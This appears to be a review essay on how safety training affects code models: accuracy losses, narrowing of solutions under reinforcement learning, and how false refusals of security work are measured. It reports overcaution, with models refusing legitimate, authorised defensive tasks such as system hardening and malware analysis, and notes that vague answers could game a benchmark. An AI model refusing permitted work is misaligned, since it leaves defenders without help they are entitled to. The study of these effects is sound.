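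Safety training may also suppress an ability without removing it. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) added safety instructions or examples to R1-7B's prompts. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 92% to between 81% and 87%, depending on the method. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because the weights hadn't changed. The team also found that disabling the neurons most specific to reasoning led the model to give fewer harmful answers.

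Liu and colleagues' results suggest that increased refusal is not the main reason coding scores fall. They measured false refusals on harmless requests that sound sensitive. After SFT, R1-14B had a false refusal rate of 45% and had lost 36 coding problems. After GRPO, its rate was almost the same, 42%, but it had lost none, so a model can evidently become much too cautious and still write code as well as before. R1-7B refused far more often after GRPO than after SFT (74% against 49%) but lost fewer coding problems. Removing restrictions had mixed effects in the coding controls of *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026). A less-restricted derivative of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model succeeded in 37.5% of runs and the original in none, but a Qwen model and its less-restricted derivative both succeeded in 2.5%.

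Liu and colleagues argue that the model learns shortcuts, refusing on superficial cues such as the word "exploit" or the standard markers around a user's message, and that memorising these cues harms its general problem-solving. The first claim fits the false refusals well, but the second is less certain. Their evidence for it is that scores improved when they added harmless requests containing the same sensitive words. Those requests also came with detailed answers from DeepSeek-R1, which could have preserved the model's reasoning regardless of the wording of the requests.

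### What reduces the loss

The simplest remedy is to mix ordinary work into the safety data. When Liu and colleagues added 627 harmless requests to the 1,000 harmful ones, R1-7B recovered 7 of the 15 HumanEval problems it had lost and 6 of the 14 from LiveCodeBench. Its false refusal rate fell from 49% to 28%, but the share of harmful requests it resisted also fell, from 90% to 86%. Developers of safety data for code already do this. *MOCHA* (2025) interleaves its safety prompts with 10,000 general coding tasks to prevent forgetting, and *PurpCode* (2025) also includes ordinary coding prompts.

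Adding reasoning examples to safety data doesn't always prevent a drop in performance. Li and colleagues trained four reasoning models on SafeChain with extra reasoning examples, and R1-7B still fell from 92% to 71% on GSM8K. Jiang and colleagues had reported a fall of only 1.5 points for the same model and test. The two teams trained and sampled the models differently, and nobody has established which difference mattered. Reasoning-style safety data looks better than short refusals, but the claim that it preserves performance hasn't held up outside the original paper.

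Li and colleagues' own method, SafeReAct, protects the old ability directly. They first make a safer copy of the model by removing its reasoning neurons. They then train a small set of added weights on the original, so that its internal activity on harmful prompts matches the copy's. A second term, the retain loss, keeps its activity on about 1,000 reasoning problems close to what it was. At step t of T, the training minimises

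α(1 − t/2T) · L_align + α(t/2T) · L_retain

where α sets the overall strength. All the weight is on safety at the start, and by the end the two terms count equally. R1-7B's harmful answers on one test fell from 45% to 1%, while its GSM8K score went from 92% to 91% and its MATH-500 score from 83% to 81%. The other three models lost no more than 2 points on either test. These are good results, but the team didn't test code.

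A penalty like the one in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning may also limit the loss. The training then maximises

reward − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Liu and colleagues used this kind of penalty in GRPO, with β at 0.001. It may have helped keep the drop in coding scores small, but GRPO also used fewer harmful prompts than SFT and trained the model on its own answers, so the small drop can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

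Developers can also average a model's weights from before and after safety training, hoping to keep most of the strengths of both versions. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) studied this approach, though mostly on tasks other than code. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) compares ways of keeping a model safe while someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. In its tests, a merging method called SafeMERGE left Mistral-7B repeating itself and unable to solve any HumanEval problems. Two defences that don't merge weights did the same, so merging may not have been the cause.

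## Does preference and reinforcement training narrow the range of solutions a model writes?

Reinforcement learning on coding tests often narrows the range of solutions a model writes. A model trained this way usually solves more problems on the first attempt, but it may solve fewer than the original model when both get a hundred attempts or more. The measured losses on code are mostly a few percentage points, and some training methods avoid them. Preference training makes programs look more alike, although it can also increase the number of different programs that run.

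### Measuring more than the first attempt

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on HumanEval. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Some problems were nearly certain successes, while on one of them a single sample had a 0.005 chance of passing. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples works is

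1 − (1 − p)^k

which comes to about 39% for that hard problem with 100 attempts. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test.

An evaluator doesn't know p, so she draws n samples and counts the c correct ones. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average. Suppose p is one half and k is 2, so the true value is 0.75. An evaluator who draws two samples will see no correct answers a quarter of the time, one half the time, and two a quarter of the time. The formula then gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which average only 0.625. Chen and colleagues use this estimator instead:

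1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only wrong answers, so the fraction is the share of groups with no correct answer. If two of ten samples are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct answer, and the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. In the earlier example the estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75 as they should. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that the estimator is unbiased. Any group of k samples is a fair trial of k attempts, so the average over all groups is also right on average. They also show that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k.

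A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@k. Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B one time in ten. After training, it solves A nine times in ten but never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

With 20 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has an 88% chance of solving B. The trained model's score never rises above 0.50, however many attempts it gets. A developer who reported only pass@1 would see a clear improvement from training.

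Sampling can't prove that a model never solves a problem. A model that fails all 256 attempts could still have a solve rate of about 1%, so a low pass@k may mean that the model has lost the ability or only that correct answers have become very rare.

Pass@k also depends on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the 100 samples more varied. A comparison at one fixed temperature could therefore favour one of the models.

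The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a correct answer. When the team drew 100 samples per problem from a fine-tuned version of Codex, picking a sample that passed the tests solved 77.5% of the problems. Picking the sample with the highest average token probability, which requires no tests, solved 44.5%.

### Results on code

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, measured Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which is already a chat variant, before and after reinforcement learning. They trained it with GRPO on 2,490 easier problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems. One version of the training rewarded the share of tests a program passed, and the other rewarded only passing all of them. They tested the model on 276 other CodeContests problems and on LiveCodeBench, drawing 256 samples per problem.

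| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@128 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.1 | 54.1 | 21.1 | 51.0 |
| Reward for share of tests passed | 25.7 | 51.6 | 26.8 | 49.3 |
| Reward only for passing all tests | 9.2 | 22.7 | 11.7 | 23.0 |

With the share-of-tests reward, the model gained about 5 points at pass@1 and lost about 2 at pass@128. The loss on CodeContests is roughly seven problems out of 276, so it could be chance. But the model's answers also became more predictable, as one would expect if its range of solutions had narrowed. The team thinks the model became almost unable to produce some correct programs that it used to write occasionally.

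Training with the all-or-nothing reward cut every score roughly in half. Bagirov and colleagues point out that such rewards are sparse and hard to learn from. Sparsity may explain part of the drop, but a model that only failed to learn should have kept roughly the same scores.

Some of the gain at pass@1 may also come from format. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored only 6.2% on MBPP, compared with Alibaba's reported 83.5%. The team had converted the MBPP tests to an input/output format and limited answers to 256 tokens, and reinforcement learning could well have taught the model to handle these conditions.

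The best-known argument that reinforcement learning narrows a model comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models from several families before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code (including LiveCodeBench) and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt (pass@1), but the base models solved more when given many (pass@k at large k). On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, and often reduces the number of problems it can solve at all.

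In *EliteReplay*, a more recent coding experiment, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) found the same pattern with larger changes. They trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base to turn questions about a database into SQL, the standard database query language, using 5,000 questions from the BIRD dataset, and tested it on others. The base model scored 25.3% at pass@1 and 73.6% at pass@128. All five training methods raised pass@1 to between 52% and 56%, but ordinary GRPO and two of the alternatives lowered pass@128 to 68–69%.

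Pass@128 can also miss a loss of variety, because it doesn't count how many different correct answers a model has. Moussa and colleagues therefore counted strategies, meaning the structure of a query once surface details are removed. A query that joins two tables, for example, uses a different strategy from one that filters through a second query nested inside it. If c_s of the n samples are correct and use strategy s, the expected number of correct strategies among k samples is

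U@k = Σ_s [1 − C(n − c_s, k) / C(n, k)]

The number of correct strategies per question is the sum of the pass@k estimates for each strategy. The MaxRL method kept pass@128 at 73.7%, almost exactly the base model's level, but produced only 6.2 correct strategies per question. The paper's own method scored 74.8% and produced 9.1 strategies.

On questions where the base model had at least two correct strategies, GRPO and the three alternatives retained only 34–39% of those strategies. This probably overstates the loss, since a second batch of samples from the base model would also have missed some of its rarer strategies. The narrowing still hurt performance on ambiguous questions. "Employees of a department", for example, could mean current employees or everyone who has ever worked there. Within 128 samples, the base model wrote correct queries for both readings on 37.0% of such questions,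 compared with 14.2% for the best of the four methods.

Some coding experiments find no trade-off. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) tests models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 71.8% in one experiment and from 67.1% to 73.1% in another. Pass@5 and pass@10 also rose in both. Ten attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since the base model in the SQL experiment trailed far behind at pass@1 and led only with many more attempts.

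### Why training on some problems affects others

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, so a model that always writes the same correct program gets full reward, and varying its solutions earns nothing extra. A KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, should preserve some of the original variety. Bagirov and colleagues used one with a coefficient (β) of 0.01, and their model still became more predictable.

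This explains why a model would settle on one solution to a problem, but not why it would stop solving other problems. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so a group in which every answer fails produces no learning signal. If training on one problem did not affect the others, the model's behaviour on problems it had never solved would not change.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics questions. They counted the training questions each model had solved at any point, then compared this with how many the original models solved in the same number of samples. The trained models solved questions faster at first, but the original models eventually overtook them. The trained models also gave fewer distinct answers to questions they had never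 solved. At least in mathematics, becoming more certain on solved questions apparently makes a model's answers to other questions less varied too.

In another mathematics experiment, the narrowing began with the opening words of the answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME competition. Across 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings and the trained model 3.2. The trained model consistently began "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning.

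The team then built a hybrid that sampled from the base model except where the two models disagreed about the most likely token. There it used the trained model's top choice, which happened for only about 4% of tokens. The hybrid's pass@1 was 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%, and its pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the accuracy gain evidently doesn't depend on losing so much variety. Because the hybrid runs both models at every step, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic tool, not a practical way to generate answers.

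### Less varied text, more distinct programs

Preference training can raise one measure of variety and lower another. For *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), Shypula, Li and colleagues wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task describes an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and asks for a function that processes it, but doesn't specify what the function should compute. The team sampled 32 programs per task from each of several Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with different kinds of post-training.

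A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as distinct if their outputs differed on at least one input. The team also measured variety in wording and in syntax, ignoring variable names when comparing syntax. The table gives differences, in standard deviations, from models that had only supervised fine-tuning. A difference of more than 0.8 in either direction is large.

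| Further training | Valid programs | Distinct valid programs | Variety of syntax | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.51 | +0.39 | −0.90 | −0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning | +3.19 | +2.49 | −2.43 | −1.20 |

The two increases for DPO could be due to chance, but those for reinforcement learning are clear. These models wrote programs that looked more alike, yet they produced more distinct working programs.

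Further training can make a model repeat itself more among the programs that run and still increase the number of distinct valid programs, because many of the less-trained model's programs crash. Suppose a model writes 32 programs, of which 12 run and 10 of those do different things. After further training, 28 of 32 run and 16 of those do different things. The number of distinct valid programs rises from 10 to 16, but their share of the programs that run falls from 83% to 57%. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, they found more duplicates from preference-tuned models than from models with only supervised fine-tuning.

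This is consistent with the pass@k results because the tasks are different. Shypula and colleagues measured how many different things a model's programs do. Correct solutions to a programming contest problem must all produce the same output, so this measure would count them as one. Variety of this kind matters to someone generating practice exercises, but it is little evidence of whether a model can still find an unusual solution to a hard problem. Their validity test is also weak, since a program can run without errors and still be useless.

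### How often the curves cross

When a trained model leads at pass@1 and the original leads at large k, their pass@k curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tests whether such crossings are statistically sound. It studies general reasoning models, so its results bear on code only indirectly. The evidence supported a crossing for DeepScaleR, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The original model hit the length limit in 7.8% of its answers and the trained one in under 1%, which could have exaggerated the trained model's lead at small k. The crossing remained even when as many as 83% of the original's cut-off failures were counted as successes.

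The data did not support a crossing for either of the two 7-billion-parameter models. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its original model at every k up to 128, though the lead was statistically clear only up to k = 33. Skywork-OR1-7B scored 3.7 points higher than its original model at pass@1 and was level with it at pass@128. Whether the curves cross therefore seems to depend on the model and its training, and the claim that reinforcement learning always narrows coverage is too strong.

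### Rewarding the best of several attempts

If ordinary training optimises pass@1, the obvious alternative is to optimise pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis do this by changing the reward for each answer. When c of n answers to a problem are correct, a correct answer gets k/n and a wrong one gets

(k/n) · [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the chance that a wrong answer would share its group of k with at least one correct answer. With n = 8 and k = 4, a correct answer gets 0.5. If only one answer is correct, each wrong answer gets 0.21, so training strongly favours the correct one. If five are correct, each wrong answer also gets 0.5, because any group of four must include a correct answer. Training then no longer favours correct answers on that problem and concentrates on harder ones. With k = 1, wrong answers get nothing and the method reduces to ordinary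 training.

On the MATH benchmark, training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to optimize pass@k with k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% and lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. Llama 3.1 8B similarly gained 5 points at pass@16 and lost 2.5 at pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis report that changing k gradually during training can improve both scores.

On code, results depend heavily on the details of the method. Bagirov and colleagues adapted the idea to partial credit and to GRPO's use of answers written by a slightly older version of the model. Their method scored 24.8% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@128 on CodeContests, and 27.2% and 52.4% on LiveCodeBench. All four scores are higher than the original model's, though the gains at pass@128 are only a little over one point. In the same experiment, a version of Walder and Karkhanis's method did worse than ordinary GRPO, scoring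 47.2% on CodeContests and 45.8% on LiveCodeBench at pass@128.

Other remedies preserve variety more directly. Song and colleagues add a bonus for answers the model has rarely given, or penalise repeated answers within a batch. In mathematics, both improved accuracy and reduced the loss of variety. For EliteReplay, Moussa and colleagues prompted the base model before training to solve 1,000 of the training questions in as many ways as it could, and kept one verified solution of each kind. During training, 5% of the weight in the objective went to reproducing those solutions. The trained model retained 62% of the base model's strategies and covered both readings of 27.0% of the ambiguous questions, which is much better than the other methods but still worse than the base model.

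Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning widens coverage if it goes on for long enough. The paper on one such method, *ProRL*, has the claim in its title, that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". Bagirov and colleagues' longer runs give it limited support on code. They measured max@128, the largest share of tests that any of 128 answers passes, on average:

| Training | LiveCodeBench max@128 | CodeContests max@128 |
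|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| One pass through the data | 58.6 | 68.8 |
| Four passes | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| Four passes, three updates per batch | 62.7 | 70.3 |

After the early loss, more training improved the model's results on both tests. It finished above its starting point on LiveCodeBench but slightly below it on CodeContests, the source of its training problems.

### Harmlessness training was not the cause

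The reinforcement-learning experiments in this section rewarded correct answers and did not train the models to refuse anything, so any narrowing in their results is not an effect of harmlessness training. Some of the preference-tuned models that Shypula and colleagues compared, such as Llama 2 Chat, were trained partly on safety data, but the comparison doesn't isolate that data's effect.

Two results described earlier come closer to answering this question, but they conflict. At large k, Bai and colleagues' 52B code model improved after helpful-and-harmless training, while Code Llama's Instruct models did worse than their base models on MBPP. Neither experiment varied the safety data alone, so neither isolates the effect of harmlessness training on coverage.

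## How is a false refusal of security work measured?

A false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses, so a model that refuses 30 out of 750 has a rate of 4%. Someone has to decide which requests are legitimate and which answers are refusals, and both decisions can change the rate a lot.

The rate also means little without the refusal rate on harmful requests. A model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe but, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues point out in *XSTest* (2023), is completely useless. A model that answers everything has a false refusal rate of zero, but it will also help people write ransomware. Subtracting the false refusal rate from the refusal rate on harmful requests gives a quick summary, which statisticians call Youden's J. Here are four invented models:

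| Model | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Very cautious | 98% | 70% | 28 |
| More selective | 90% | 8% | 82 |

Someone who looked only at harmful requests would prefer the very cautious model to the selective one. The difference weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a developer may reasonably think that helping one ransomware author is worse than refusing several administrators.

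### Meta's borderline requests

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, defines the false refusal rate as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones, but its test counts every refusal, whatever the reason.

The dataset has 750 prompts on a wide range of security topics, including defence. The prompts are borderline, meaning they may look malicious to a model but show no malicious intent. The paper's example of an ambiguous request is one for help with scanning a network's ports. Another example, not from the paper, would be a request for a script that checks whether any staff passwords appear on a list of common ones.

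The CyberSecEval 2 paper includes none of the 750 prompts and doesn't explain how Meta wrote them or who checked that they were benign. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) describes them as synthetic challenges modeled on capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems. That description better fits another part of the benchmark, which tests whether models can exploit flawed programs.

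The test software detects refusals by searching each answer for keywords, according to Meta's instructions for running it, *MITRE and FRR Benchmarks*. The harmful half of the comparison has 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, in ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For these requests, one language model expands on each answer, and another judges whether the expanded answer would help someone carry out the attack.

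Because of this mismatch, a model could score well by being vague. Suppose it replies to every request with two sentences of general advice. The keyword check would find no refusal, and the judge may well rate the advice as unhelpful to an attacker. The model would then look ideal on both measures even though it hadn't helped anyone.

In March and April 2024, Bhatt and colleagues ran the tests on Meta's Llama 3 and Code Llama models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. Several models had false refusal rates below 15%, but Code Llama 70B refused 70% of the benign prompts (about 525). Its score on the attack requests was close to those of the other leading models, so that half of the test did not reveal the problem. The team cautions that commercial models such as GPT-4 may have additional filters, so comparing them with open models isn't quite fair.

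Models may also have become more cautious about the attack requests. On average, they complied with 52% of them in the first version of the tests, from December 2023, and with 28% in 2024. The earlier models complied much more often with requests to help find machines on a network than with requests to help an intruder avoid detection or run code, but that gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 10. Bhatt and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise more kinds of attack. But finding machines on a network is also routine defensive work, so the same change could mean that models refuse more defenders.

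### Results from 2025

*PurpCode* reports results for newer models on both halves of the test. The table shows them as percentages, along with scores on two other tests, XSCode and XSTest.

| Model | Benign security requests answered | Safe responses to attack requests | XSCode | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 84.7 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0 | 96.8 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
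| o4-mini | 92.5 | 99.6 | 85.9 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.2 | 98.1 | 86.9 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.5 | 98.3 | 87.6 | 94.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on both halves, so these models don't show a simple trade-off between refusing attackers and helping defenders. It failed to answer about 29 of the 750 benign requests, compared with about 169 for Qwen3-32B. With this many prompts, a score near 94% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. DeepSeek-R1's 1.5-point lead over o4-mini could therefore be chance, but Qwen3-32B's score is too low for chance to explain.

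These figures don't show whether false refusals have become rarer since 2024, because *PurpCode* replaced Meta's keyword check with a language model, which it considered more accurate. It also replaced the judge for attack requests, because the original often wrongly flagged conceptual explanations that wouldn't enable an attack.

The team also gave every model a system prompt with general safety rules, which can change refusal rates considerably. When Röttger and colleagues added a safety prompt to a small Mistral model, it fully refused 9.6% of harmless questions, up from 0.8%. Removing the original system prompt from Llama 2 cut its rate from 38% to 14%. Some of Qwen3-32B's refusals may therefore come from the added prompt.

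All five models are now more than a year old. Meta still includes the false refusal test in CyberSecEval 4, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of 2026 models on it.

### How other tests bear on security

XSTest has 250 safe questions, which Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Its prompts closest to computing are a pair about killing a Python process and killing a person. Most of the others are about things like gutting a fish or building a weapon in Minecraft. XSTest measures whether a model overreacts to alarming words, but not whether it will help with a security task. In *PurpCode*'s results, Qwen3-32B answered 94.4% of XSTest but only 77.5% of Meta's security prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 did better on the security prompts.

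Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench*, a much larger set of 80,000 prompts in ten general categories such as violence, privacy and hate. They had one language model write harmful prompts and turn each into five borderline ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models considered safe. Across 32 models, those that refused toxic prompts more often also tended to refuse safe ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. That result comes from a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts, which the team selected because several leading models had already refused them, so refusal rates on it are high by design.

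*FORTRESS* (2025) tests for both harmful compliance and false refusals, but it covers national security and public safety in general. An overall score therefore can't show how a model handles computer security work in particular.

XSCode, from *PurpCode*, is closer to ordinary programming, with 589 short, benign requests for code. The *PurpCode* team generated about 5,000 candidates using security terms from Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws, and filtered them with a language model. Six graduate students then chose the final prompts from more than 3,000 candidates in a combined 24 hours. That is less than half a minute per candidate, probably enough to spot an obviously bad prompt but not to consider a doubtful one carefully.

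The XSCode score counts both refusals and insecure code as failures. Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest XSCode score in the table and the highest score on Meta's benign prompts, so it may have lost points on XSCode by writing code with security flaws rather than by refusing. We'd need to count its refusals separately to find its false refusal rate.

### What counts as a refusal

Keyword matching is fast and takes little compute, but it can make mistakes in both directions. It can flag a helpful answer that begins "I can't see your network, but this script will list the open ports," because "I can't" is a typical refusal phrase. It can also miss a refusal that only recommends hiring a consultant. A keyword list could also catch almost every refusal from one model but miss many from another. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4 used nearly the same short sentence for all its full refusals, while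 other models' refusals were often long and varied.

Cui and colleagues compared keyword matching with GPT-4's judgments and found gaps of 2.4% for a version of GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B, which they consider minimal. Such gaps hardly matter for an older model such as Claude 2.1, which refused 73% of their prompts, but they would matter a great deal for a model that fails to answer only 3.9%.

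A language model used as a judge can assess more of the answer, but its instructions also affect the count. *PurpCode*'s judge labels each answer as a refusal, irrelevant, unsafe or appropriate, and the score counts everything except "appropriate" as a false refusal. A model that has become less capable can therefore look overcautious. After a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with a secure-coding method called SafeCoder, the share of Meta's benign requests it answered fell from 90.1% to 26.3%. *PurpCode* attributes this drop to false refusals, but the model's HumanEval+ score also fell, from 79.9% to 48.8%, so some of the replies counted as refusals may have been muddled or irrelevant.

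How to count partial refusals is a larger source of disagreement. Röttger and colleagues count them separately. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, so its false refusal rate is 38% if only full refusals count and 59.6% if partial ones count too. Many of the partial refusals gave a useful answer after a warning, which is annoying but still helps the user.

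*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses both conventions. On one set of benign prompts, called FalseReject, it counts safe partial answers as help:

(full answers + safe partial answers) / all benign prompts

On XSTest, it counts partial refusals as errors and combines them with harmful requests that the model fully answered:

(250/450) × (full and partial refusals / benign prompts) + (200/450) × (full answers / harmful prompts)

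Suppose a model fully answers 80 of 100 benign requests, partly answers 12 and refuses 8. The first convention counts the partial answers as successes and gives a success rate of 92%, while the second counts them as refusals and gives a refusal rate of 20%. How partial answers are counted matters more for models trained to give safe completions. The combined formula doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. A model that refuses everything scores 56% wrong, and one that fully answers everything scores 44% wrong.

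To check a judge, researchers can have several people or models label the same answers. Raw agreement looks impressive when refusals are rare. Two judges who each mark 5% of answers as refusals at random will agree on 90.5% of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those judges agreed on 95% of the answers, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Röttger and colleagues' human annotators reached values from 0.89 to 0.97, depending on the model. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 sets of prompts that ask for malicious code and found that none included an agreement statistic for its refusal labels.

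### How a small judge error distorts a low rate

Let p be a model's true false refusal rate. Suppose the judge wrongly marks a share a of the real answers as refusals and misses a share m of the real refusals. The measured rate is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

When refusals are rare, nearly all responses are real answers, so even a small value of a produces many false alarms. The table shows what happens for a fairly good judge with a = 3% and m = 5%.

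| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged responses that are real refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 24% |
| 4% | 6.7% | 57% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 89% |
| 70% | 67.4% | 99% |

A judge like this would hardly affect the result for Code Llama 70B. But a model that refuses 1% of benign requests would have a measured rate of 3.9%, almost four times its true rate and the same as Claude Sonnet 4's in 2025. The judge would also obscure differences between good models. A model that refuses twice as often, at 2%, would have a measured rate of only 4.8%.

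Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates:

p = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − m)

If the judge wrongly flags 3% of real answers (*a* = 3%), a measured rate of 3.9% corresponds to a true rate of about 1%. If *a* is 1%, the true rate is about 3%. It takes a lot of checking to estimate *a* precisely enough to distinguish these cases. If a reviewer found that the judge had wrongly flagged six of 200 real answers, the estimate of *a* would be 3%, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

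When the measured refusal rate is low, it's easier to read every response the judge flagged. A rate of 3.9% on 750 prompts means reading only about 29 responses. The researcher should also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many refusals the judge missed.

### Which requests are really benign

A measured false refusal rate can be wrong even if the judge classifies every response correctly, because some prompts may be mislabeled. Cui and colleagues give an example for OR-Bench in which 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts are toxic. Their panel of models wrongly passes 16% of the toxic prompts and wrongly rejects 4% of the safe ones, which leaves 16 toxic prompts and 864 safe ones. About 1.8% of the "safe" set is then toxic, and a model that refused only the toxic prompts would still have a false refusal rate of 1.8%. The true share is probably smaller, since fewer than 10% of their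 actual candidates were toxic.

Dual-use security requests are harder to label. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that many prompts in such tests could be either safe or unsafe. One example attack request in their paper is for a script that scans a network for services with remote-execution vulnerabilities. A penetration tester might send the same request, but the test counts a helpful answer as a failure. Training a model to do better on the harmful half could therefore cause false refusals that the benign half doesn't detect.

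In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), the security company Irregular proposes a more systematic way to decide whether a model should refuse a request. Experts currently have to apply the framework's five criteria by hand. The framework also considers each prompt in isolation, so it could miss an attacker who splits a malicious project into several harmless-looking requests, as Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges.

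The type of request also matters. Young and Moody distinguish between asking how a keylogger works and asking for a working one. In their unpublished test, 13 coding models refused harmful requests for explanations 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points more often than matching requests for code. If a similar gap exists for benign requests, a test set of mostly questions could give a very different false refusal rate from one of mostly coding tasks.

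Synthetic prompts also make it hard to estimate how often refusals interrupt real work. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals, which is why test designers look for borderline cases. Qwen3-32B has a failure rate of 22.5% on Meta's 750 prompts. If one in twenty of an analyst's requests were like those prompts, that rate would affect about 1% of her requests. But a full-time malware analyst might send almost nothing but such requests. Her prompts would probably also include logs, code and earlier conversation, which could make refusals less likely, or more likely if they added alarming words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* avoids some of this uncertainty by using prompts from a real, authorised cyber-defence competition.

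## Which defensive tasks are refused, and what triggers the refusal?

In the main study of prompts from real defenders, models most often refused to help with securing systems and analysing malware. They refused prompts containing attack terms such as "exploit" nearly three times as often as other prompts. Telling a model that the work was authorised didn't seem to reduce refusals, though newer models vary in how they respond to this.

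*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study by researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, covers 2,390 conversations, each with one prompt and one answer. They come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. The students had permission to do this work, so the researchers count every refusal as a mistake.

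Some of the requests weren't defensive in the usual sense. One student wanted a "sprayer", a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition. The purpose was legitimate, but a developer could reasonably want a model to be cautious about writing such a tool.

The team counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. If each model answered about a third of the conversations, these gaps are probably too large to be chance. The rates also varied widely by task. These are five of the team's eight categories:

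| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The paper doesn't report the number of prompts in each category. A rate of 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16, with a standard error of 12 points, or 70 out of 160, with a standard error of 4. The true refusal rate for hardening may therefore be no higher than the rate for malware analysis.

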